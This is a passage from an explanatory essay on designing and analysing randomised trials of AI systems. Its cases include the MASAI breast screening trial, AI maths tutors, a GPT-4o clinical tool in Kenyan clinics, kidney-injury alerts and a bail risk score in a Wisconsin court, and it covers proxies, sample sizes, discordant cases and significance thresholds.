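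Interval cancers are better evidence because women in both arms discover them in the same way, usually by noticing symptoms. They also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If the AI helps radiologists catch dangerous tumours earlier, fewer should appear between screening rounds. But better reading can't prevent all interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%).

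#### What the non-inferiority margin allowed

Gommers and colleagues tested for non-inferiority, as the PROTEUS team did. This is a sensible aim when a new system saves something valuable, such as radiologists' time. A programme short of radiologists might adopt the AI even if it prevented no additional interval cancers.

The non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the researchers would accept, was a 20% relative increase in the interval cancer rate. The whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate in the AI arm to the rate in the double-reading arm therefore had to lie below 1.20. At the rate in the double-reading arm, a 20% increase would mean about 19 more interval cancers among 53,000 women, in return for about 48,000 fewer readings. Whether that exchange is acceptable is a value judgement.

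The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. To show that AI reduced interval cancers, the whole confidence interval would have had to be below 1. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* nevertheless reported that AI had reduced the number of interval cancers. The number was lower in the AI arm, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

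In a non-inferiority trial, mistakes that make the arms more alike also make success easier. If half the women in the AI arm had accidentally received standard reading, any harm from the AI would have looked half as large. In MASAI, only 368 of the 53,052 women assigned to AI (0.7%) received standard reading at some point, mostly because the software failed. Contamination is harder to rule out. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to choose an arm, so the same people read for both and may have carried what they learned from the AI into standard reading.

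#### Where the extra cancers came from

Differential detection also affects sensitivity, which here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The statistically significant gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence of benefit than the interval cancer rate. If the AI had prevented no interval cancers, its arm would still have had 93, and sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the gain would have appeared even if every extra cancer detected had been harmless.

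Over the whole follow-up, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other. Randomisation should have given the two arms similar numbers of tumours at the start. Unless chance explains them, the 65 extra diagnoses must therefore be overdiagnosed cancers or cancers that would otherwise have been found later. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two, because cancers found early should be missing from the next round.

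The interval cancers give some reason for optimism. There were 43 of the more aggressive invasive subtypes in the AI arm and 59 in the other arm, while other interval cancers were about equally common in both. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, and Gommers and colleagues present it only as a description. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* notes a less welcome result. Radiologists using AI found more in situ and slow-growing cancers at screening, without a matching fall in such cancers between rounds.

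Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". That is a reasonable judgement about screening in general, but nobody has tested it for AI-supported reading. As Sánchez points out, none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial is good evidence for using the AI to reduce radiologists' workload, since they could do far fewer readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but it does not yet show that fewer women will die.

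### When follow-up ends too soon

An outcome can be measured accurately and still mislead researchers about later effects. In schools, for example, help with exercises may reduce what pupils can later do alone.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutors based on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. The experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes in grades nine to eleven, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics course.

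The trial had three arms. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which resembled the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot, and others with GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The rest practised without AI. All the pupils then took an exam on the same material without AI. The table compares the average grades in the two AI arms with those of pupils who never had access.

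| | Practice, with AI available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If the pupils without AI had averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17% reduction would put the GPT Base group at about 50.

If the researchers had stopped after the practice sessions, they would have recommended both chatbots, but the exam showed that one did harm and the other had no clear benefit. Practice grades measured what a pupil and a chatbot could do together, and GPT Base could supply the answer. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used it as a "crutch". Asking the pupils would not have revealed the problem either, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. This is according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work.

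Pupils need this year's algebra to follow next year's lessons, so their results on an exam without AI matter even if they will have AI for the rest of their lives. Bastani and colleagues also argue that AI makes mistakes and its users must be able to check its work, though this argument weakens as models improve. If a school only wanted finished exercises, the practice grade would be the right outcome. The exam is only a proxy for lasting knowledge, and four sessions at one school can't show whether the gap would persist or whether pupils would learn to use the chatbot more sensibly.

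Professionals may lose skills too. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. A randomised trial could test for loss of skill by ending with several weeks in which doctors in both arms work without the system.

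### When a proxy is good enough

Researchers who rely on proxies can reasonably argue that welfare outcomes are often rare, slow to appear and expensive to measure. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. If the 12% reduction it observed is real, a trial would need nearly 590,000 women per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Rare events also limited a trial in Kenyan clinics, covered in the next section. If every developer had to wait for results from trials this large, some useful systems would reach people years late, and many would never have a trial.

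Researchers can reduce the cost of measuring welfare by linking a trial to the registers of cancers, hospital admissions and deaths that health services already keep, instead of examining everyone again. Where no register exists, they can measure welfare in a random sample of participants. In the telephone example, interviewing 1,000 women from each arm would give about 80% power to detect a rise in check-up attendance from 48% to 54%, however many women the service calls.

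Researchers can also report early outcomes while keeping a later one as the main test. *ScreenTrustMRI*, a breast cancer screening trial like MASAI, does this. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that the team used AI to select women with a clear mammogram but a high risk score, then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or no scan. The protocol provided for an early report on the cancers that MRI detected, but the main outcome is advanced breast cancer within 27 months. Health services may act on the early report before the main result is known. ScienceBlog reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already introduced AI, mainly because they lack staff.

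Sometimes a proxy is defensible even as the main outcome. The INSPIRE trials counted days of treatment with extended-spectrum antibiotics, although what matters to patients is avoiding resistant infections and recovering safely. This choice was defensible because there was already good reason to think that unnecessary use does harm, and hospitals in both arms recorded prescriptions in the same way. But the prompts targeted prescribing directly, and prescriptions could also have fallen because patients did not get antibiotics they needed. The researchers therefore also compared transfers to intensive care and length of stay to check that patients were safe.

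Proxies are also more reliable for ruling out a benefit than for establishing one. A hospital can learn from its own logs within a few weeks whether nurses ignore an alarm, and if they do, the alarm can't help patients by changing what nurses do. But even if nurses answer every alarm, the hospital still doesn't know whether patients recover more often. A developer whose only evidence is that nurses responded to the alarm can report that, but has no grounds for advertising that the alarm saves lives.

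## How large must the trial be, and how should its results be analysed?

Trials that measure welfare often need many participants because the outcomes are rare or the effects small. For a yes/no outcome, researchers can estimate how many people they need in each arm with the formula

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the proportion of people with the outcome, averaged over the two arms, and δ is the difference between the arms that the trial should be able to detect. The formula assumes arms of equal size, the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. For the tutor that raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, it gives 16 × 0.55 × 0.45/0.1², or 396 pupils per arm, close to the figure of 390 given earlier.

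The 16 comes from requiring that 80% of trials detect a true effect of size δ at the 5% significance level. The difference between the two arms' proportions has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A result is significant if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7p(1 − p)/δ², and the 15.7 rounds to 16. Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the size of the trial. Researchers who randomise clinicians or hospitals must also multiply n by the design effect.

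### Advice that changes nothing

In most drug trials, nearly everyone in the treatment arm takes the drug. An algorithm may give advice on every patient without changing most patients' care, because the doctor already agreed with the advice or ignores it, and the patients whose care is unchanged dilute the average effect.

Suppose a complication affects 20% of patients, and a system lowers the risk by 5 percentage points whenever it changes the treatment. If it changed everyone's treatment, the trial would need about 1,000 patients per arm. If it changes the treatment of one patient in ten, the average effect is only 0.5 points, and the trial needs about 100,000 per arm. In general, if the system changes the action in a fraction f of cases, the trial needs 1/f² times as many patients as it would if the system changed the action in every case.

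Fractions this low do occur. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which Kenyan clinicians had used a language model. The clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of consultations, made minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%. If only the major changes matter to patients, a trial needs nearly 60 times as many consultations as it would if clinicians made major changes in every one. The fraction can also be close to zero. In the trial in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 17.1% of patients had an ultrasound scan of the heart when doctors received the AI's reports, compared with 17.3% when they did not. Deaths did not differ significantly either.

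A hospital might run the trial anyway with the 10,000 patients per arm that it can recruit. The trial would then have a 14% chance of detecting the half-point effect. To reach significance, the estimate would have to be at least 1.1 points, more than twice the true effect. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

### Analysing only the discordant cases

A discordant case is one in which the system would lead to a different action from the comparison condition. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* that, when a trial compares two diagnostic tests, only patients for whom the tests disagree can be expected to fare differently. If the tests agree, the patient gets the same treatment whichever test the doctor follows.

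In the example above, 10,000 patients per arm would include about 1,000 discordant cases, among which the system would reduce complications from 200 to 150. The other 9,000 patients in each arm would have about 1,800 complications, and chance alone would typically make the two arms' totals for these patients differ by about 54, which is more than the 50 complications the system would prevent. If the researchers leave these patients out of the analysis, they need only the 1,000 discordant cases per arm that the formula gives for a 5-point effect, which they can find by screening 10,000 patients per arm instead of 100,000.

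To identify the discordant cases, researchers can run the software on every patient but hide its output in the comparison arm, as the INSPIRE team did. They also need to know what the clinician would have done without the advice. They can observe this in the comparison arm, but in the AI arm the advice may have changed her decision. If they used her final decision, they would count a clinician who changed her mind to follow the advice as having agreed with it from the start, and would exclude the patients whom the system affected. Clinicians in both arms could instead record a provisional decision before the software displays anything, although this takes time and may make them more careful.

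Alternatively, researchers can randomise only the discordant cases. In *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trial comparing two scans for blocked fallopian tubes. They assume that the scans disagree for 8.4% of women. Of these women, 58% would have a baby within a year if doctors followed the newer scan and 48% if they followed the older one. The trial needs 780 discordant cases and has to scan 9,286 women to find them. By the formula above, a trial that randomised and analysed everyone would need about 56,000 women in each arm.

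Such plans are sensitive to their assumptions. The 8.4% is the lowest rate at which the two scans could disagree, given their accuracy. If the scans erred independently, they would disagree for 21% of women, but the newer scan would more often be the wrong one, and the trial would have to scan about 23,000 women. Elzner and colleagues therefore propose recalculating the sample size partway through the trial, using the overall success rate so that nobody has to compare the arms early.

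When researchers randomise only discordant cases, staff know that every patient in the trial has an ambiguous diagnosis. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that this could influence treatment and make recruitment harder. Silent running avoids the problem in the comparison arm because staff there see no output to disagree with. A later section describes related estimators for systems that decide who gets help.

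All these designs assume that the system has no effect where the action is the same. This assumption can fail, for example, because reading the advice takes time that the doctor could have spent on the patient, or because agreement from the software may make her too confident to check again. The assumption would have been wrong in INSPIRE's pneumonia trial, because the prompts changed which antibiotic doctors chose first. An analysis of only those patients whose orders triggered a prompt would have missed most of the effect.

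Researchers can check whether the system affects concordant cases by comparing the arms among those patients, but the check is weak. With 9,000 such patients per arm, the confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either way. Researchers could therefore miss a harm of half a point, which would cancel nearly all the benefit to the discordant cases. It is safer to report the result for all patients as well, even if it is imprecise.

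Sometimes the software's output alone identifies the cases in which an effect is most likely. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI system warned doctors when an electrocardiogram suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the AI arm and 4.3% in the other. The reduction occurred mainly among flagged patients, whose hazard of death was 31% lower in the AI arm (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). Flags are defined in the same way in both arms and require no input from the doctor, although a flagged patient is not necessarily a discordant case, since the doctor may already have known of the danger.

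### A language model in 16 Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a randomised trial of a newer version of the Kenyan tool. Penda Health, a private company, runs the 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff who see patients are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. As an officer types notes into the electronic record, the tool sends them, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tool then shows a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions on diagnosis and treatment, which the officer is free to ignore.

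The researchers randomised 103 officers, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither group knew which arm a patient was in.

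The trial had 80% power to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The formula gives about 2,400 patients per arm, or 3,500 with the design effect of 1.5 that the researchers assumed. Their target of 9,000 in total also allowed for losses. But halving failures was a lot to expect. If the tool led to major changes in only 13% of consultations, as the earlier version had, those consultations would have to account for at least half of all failures, and the tool would have to prevent nearly all of them. The new version may have led to major changes in more consultations, since it ran automatically instead of waiting for the officer to click a button.

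Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison arm. The table shows the adjusted results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less common with AI.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
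| Treatment failure | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

Physicians assessed the notes from 2,000 consultations, and the improvement they found is statistically convincing. Agweyu and colleagues take it as evidence of better care, but officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers followed only 20% in full and another 57% in part.

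#### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Failures were slightly more common in the AI arm, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours AI. The unadjusted ratio is 1.08. The likely reason is that the arms were spread unevenly over the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI arm and 401 in the other. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

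| | AI: failures/patients | Comparison: failures/patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90/3,000 (3.0%) | 40/1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9/1,000 (0.9%) | 36/3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99/4,000 (2.5%) | 76/4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but appears harmful overall because most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

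The Kenyan researchers' model allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, which also gave an officer with many patients and many failures less influence than in the raw totals. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but because adjustment changed the direction of the result, it depends more than usual on the statistical model. Randomising officers separately within each clinic would have made the arms more even from the start.

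Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the common average.

#### The 254 missing consultations

The paper calls its main analysis intention-to-treat, but it excludes 254 consultations (130 in the AI arm and 124 in the other) because departures from the protocol made it unclear which arm the patient had experienced. An intention-to-treat analysis would include them. The methods section states that such consultations were included, which contradicts the results section.

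These exclusions probably did not change the conclusion. At the overall failure rate, the 254 consultations would contain about five failures. But these consultations may not be typical, since some departures from the protocol involved patients who saw more than one officer, perhaps because their problems were complicated. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the other. The paper's per-protocol analysis, which is meant to include only patients treated as planned, gives the same odds ratio as the main analysis, but this offers little reassurance because the two analyses differ by only 33 patients.

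#### What the null result rules out

The odds ratio for treatment failure was not significantly different from 1 (P = 0.13, the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect). The confidence interval includes a 45% reduction in the odds but just excludes a halving, the effect that the trial was designed to detect. It also excludes an increase of more than 8%.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair in absolute terms, because their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. But the model cost only $0.04 per consultation. If it prevents one failure in every 200 consultations, each prevented failure costs $8 in model fees, which many health services would willingly pay. The trial would have needed about 33,000 patients to detect a reduction of that size, from 2% to 1.5%,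 even if none were lost to follow-up.

The trial also does not establish that the tool is safe, although the abstract calls it safe. Fourteen patients in the AI arm died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other arm, and the interval runs from a 70% reduction to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the data provide little evidence about rare harms. Simulations run after the first results indicated that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

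### Adjusting for what was known at the start

Covariate adjustment takes account of participants' characteristics when estimating the effect. In a large randomised trial, its main use is to reduce noise. Some pupils will pass their exam with or without a tutor, and last year's marks help to predict which. Comparing pupils with similar earlier marks reduces the variation in results that is due to differences between pupils.

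The gain from adjusting for a covariate depends on how well it predicts the outcome. If their correlation is ρ, linear adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5 between earlier marks and passing, the variance falls by a quarter, and the tutoring trial needs about 290 pupils per arm instead of 390.

Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend using an AI model's prediction of each participant's outcome as a covariate. If the prediction is useless, the regression gives it almost no weight, so including it does little harm. The system under test may already produce a suitable prediction, such as a risk score, which can be used if it is recorded in both arms before anyone acts on it. Arbour and colleagues warn against filling in each participant's unobserved outcome with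 the AI's prediction, because that biases the estimate unless the predictions are right on average.

Adjustment usually reduces variance modestly. Arbour and colleagues cite a study of 50 biomedical trials in which it typically reduced variance by 13% for continuous outcomes and only 5% for yes/no outcomes. In eight large social experiments, the typical reduction was about 25%. These reductions are useful, but they can't make up for a hundredfold increase in the required sample size due to dilution.

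Researchers should adjust only for characteristics that the system could not have changed. One further analysis of the Kenyan trial adjusted for several more variables, including the diagnosis, and the odds ratio moved to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). But officers recorded the diagnosis after the tool had begun to advise them, and the tool apparently improved their diagnoses. Adjusting for diagnosis may therefore remove part of the tool's effect or introduce bias.

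### Several outcomes

The Kenyan trial also compared at least eight measures of prescribing and of care for high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition. The only significant difference was that officers with the tool identified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (P = 0.023). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had recognised some patients as already diabetic. Chance is at least as good an explanation when researchers test this many measures.

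The simplest protection is to name one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence. Researchers who want to draw firm conclusions from several outcomes can divide the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes (the Bonferroni correction). With eight outcomes, each P value has to be below 0.006. The diabetes result fails this test, but the improvements in notes (P < 0.001 for each) would pass.

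### Effects that differ between people

The average effect of a system can be near zero even when it helps some people and harms others. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up that told clinicians when a patient's blood tests showed a sudden decline in kidney function. They randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. In the comparison arm, the system generated alerts but did not show them to clinicians. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury.

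At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). That is about 27 more deaths than expected at the rate for patients without alerts. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with alerts. An external safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but its analyses were not broken down by hospital.

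This is worth taking seriously because the researchers added a test for differences between hospitals to the protocol before alerts began at either of these two, and because death is hard to misclassify. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2024 meta-analysis, reports that Wilson's team considered the harm real.

There are also good reasons for doubt. The planned test across all six hospitals was borderline (P = 0.05), and the researchers thought of separating teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways. Multiplying the P values by 31, a rather harsh correction, raises the value for the main outcome from 0.006 to 0.19 and the value for deaths from 0.001 to 0.03. The researchers also found no sign that the changes in care they measured explained the deaths.

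Other kidney-alert trials have found effects in different subgroups. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2015 trial found more dialysis among surgical patients. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested alerts about three kinds of drug that may harm the kidneys. They found no such difference between surgical and medical patients. Among all 5,060 patients there was no significant benefit, but risk was 12% lower among those taking proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid (P = 0.02). The researchers had planned to examine this group, but it was one of three, and stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of the apparent benefit. They had also expected alerts to help patients on anti-inflammatory painkillers, for which the medical case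 was strongest, but saw no benefit there. Chance would produce a different subgroup in each trial, although the alerts also differed.

Acting on a possible harm can require less proof than acting on a possible benefit. Nearly twice as many deaths at two hospitals is reason enough to switch off an alert with no proven benefit, or to keep it only within another trial. The result for proton pump inhibitors justifies a new trial in patients taking those drugs, but it is too weak to justify advertising the alert to hospitals.

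#### Planning the search

To show that an effect differs between two groups, researchers have to test the difference itself. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other may only mean that one group was larger. With two equal groups, each group's estimate uses half the participants and has twice the variance of the overall estimate, so the estimated difference between the groups has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

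Wilder and Zhou recommend that researchers preregister either the subgroups they will compare or the algorithm they will use to search for them. Kosuke Imai and Michael Lingzhi Li published a method for the second approach in 2025. In its simplest form, researchers split the participants at random and train a machine-learning model on one part to predict who benefits most. They then use the model to rank the people in the other part, divide them into groups, such as fifths, and compare the trial's arms within each group. Because the model was not trained on these people's outcomes, chance patterns it learned from the first part should not reappear in the second. The confidence intervals rely on the randomisation, so they are valid even if the model is poor, though the groups will then have similar effects.

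Such a search can suggest whom to enrol next. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the use of this kind of modelling in a secondary analysis of the first kidney-alert trial. The analysis identified older patients, women and people with better initial kidney function as likely to benefit. A hospital would want to see the same pattern in new patients before limiting its alerts to these groups.

### A stricter threshold

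*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, proposes common standards for trials that measure how AI affects people's performance, behaviour or wellbeing. Its 33 guidelines are based on five principles, which concern whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, how far the result generalises, whether the statistics support the result, and whether others can check and repeat the work.

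It also offers a template for stating results. For the Kenyan trial, the statement would be roughly: in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, assigning clinical officers to the AI tool changed the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by an estimated −23% (−45% to +8%), compared with the same record system without the tool.

The most contentious guideline lowers the significance threshold for new claims about AI's effects from 0.05 to 0.005, as a group of researchers proposed for science in general in 2018. The argument for it is that early trials set precedents, researchers in a young field have many ways to analyse their data, and false positives can lead to harmful deployments. But a stricter threshold makes trials larger or rarer. Keeping 80% power at 0.005 takes about 70% more participants, or 660 pupils per arm in the tutoring trial instead of 390.

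The table shows what this could mean if one in ten of the systems that researchers test really works. In the second row, researchers have the same total number of participants as in the first, so they run fewer trials.

| Threshold | Trials | Working systems detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 80 | 45 |
| 0.005, larger trials | 590 | 47 | 3 |
| 0.005, trials of the original size | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |

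At the usual threshold, more than a third of the positive results are false. The stricter threshold removes nearly all of these but misses many systems that work. Which is better depends on what follows a positive result. If a health service would adopt the system nationally, the stricter threshold is better, because the usual one would put 45 systems that don't work into national use. If it would run a second trial first, that trial would catch most of the false positives, so the usual threshold is better for the first trial.

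The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for very large preregistered trials, with more than 1,000 people per group. The exception for large trials is hard to justify by the risk of false positives, because an ineffective system has a 5% chance of passing the 0.05 threshold however many people take part. Without it, though, the electrocardiogram trial's reduction in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, which corresponds to a P value of about 0.02, would count as no more than suggestive.

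The guidelines also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists, and call this conservative. For the tutor, an effect of that size would raise the pass rate by 15 to 20 percentage points. Few systems that only advise a professional are likely to have an effect that large, so trials planned this way would often be too small at either threshold.

A stricter threshold does not replace preregistration either. The higher death rate in the two non-teaching hospitals had a P value of 0.003, which would meet the stricter threshold, even though the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data.

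## What does a trial measure when a person makes the final decision?

A decision support system affects outcomes only through the person it advises, so a trial that finds no effect does not show that the model is poor. People may ignore good advice, or receive it too late or in a form they can't use. In those cases, retraining the model would not help.

Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model was evidently good enough to help, so the problem was how the physicians used it.

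Researchers can narrow down the cause of a null result by recording the system's recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome for every case in both arms. If people agree with the recommendation equally often whether or not they see it, the advice isn't changing decisions. If agreement rises but outcomes stay the same, the changed decisions are no better than the old ones. This can happen even with an accurate model, because a model that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong in most of the cases where an expert disagrees with it. Researchers need screen logs, interviews or another arm that displays the same advice differently to find out whether people rejected the advice or never noticed it, since agreement rates can't distinguish the two.

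### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

When someone is arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release them on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to help with this decision. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

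*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on the first randomised trial of the PSA. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not choose which arm a case went into. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from its first 12 months.

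The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. But the judge had not simply ignored it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data, and their counts give the following rates of cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
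| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

With the PSA, the judge required cash bail more often when the score recommended it and less often when it did not. These shifts cancelled out in the overall rate of cash bail. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the advice changed some decisions, but the important question is whether it improved them.

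### When nobody sees the outcome of the other decision

Researchers can observe whether a person released on a signature bond commits a crime, but if the judge sets cash bail, they can't observe what that person would have done on a signature bond. The judge's decisions therefore determine which outcomes the data contain, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by what would happen on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for somebody who then offends, and a false positive is cash bail for somebody who would not have offended. Researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives. Even so, a randomised trial reveals how much the advice changes the number of false positives, as an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each arm shows:

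| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no offence | 560 | 580 |
| Signature bond, offence | 140 | 120 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 300 |

The score prevents 20 false negatives. Suppose G of the 1,000 defendants in an arm would not offend on a signature bond. Nobody knows G, but randomisation makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance. Of these G people, the judge gave signature bonds to 560 without the score and 580 with it, so there were G − 560 false positives without the score and G − 580 with it. The score therefore also prevents 20 false positives, whatever G is, and total errors fall by 40 per 1,000 defendants.

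The error rate in each arm remains very uncertain. G could be anywhere from 580 to 860, so the judge without the score could be wrong in 16% to 44% of cases. Apart from chance variation, the trial identifies the exact difference between the two arms' error rates, but not the error rate in either arm.

The argument holds only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. It would fail if the judge responded to a high score by ordering monitoring or drug tests, because a defendant on a signature bond would then face different conditions in the two arms. Judges in Dane County can impose such conditions, and neither analysis accounts for them.

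Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that they count cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even someone who would also offend on cash bail. Imai and colleagues had tried to separate these people from the rest. They call a case preventable if the person would offend only under the more lenient decision, risky if the person would offend under either decision, and safe if the person would offend under neither. A useful score should make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones.

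If a stricter decision never makes anyone more likely to offend, the trial can show the direction of these effects. When offences rise in the arm with the score, the judge must have been more lenient in preventable cases. This assumption may not hold, since raising the money for bail might push a poor defendant into crime. To estimate the size of the effects, Imai and colleagues also had to assume that their records contained everything that influenced both the judge and the defendant's later behaviour. The records left out what the judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job and family, so the researchers tested how much such gaps could change the results. They found signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards risky men, with no substantial effect on racial differences. They call the evidence suggestive because only 400 of the defendants were women.

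#### The judge, the score or both

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the PSA would have done without the judge, although no arm of the trial tested this. When the judge and the score agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In the arm without the PSA, the judge chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the score recommended cash bail, and researchers can see how these defendants behaved. In another 89 cases the judge required cash bail against the score's recommendation, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

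The researchers can still calculate bounds by assuming first that all 89 would have offended and then that none would. In this arm alone, the difference in error rates between judge and score could lie within a range 19 percentage points wide. Data from the other arm and the defendants' characteristics narrow the range. The method works for any algorithm that researchers can run on the old cases, including one developed after the trial.

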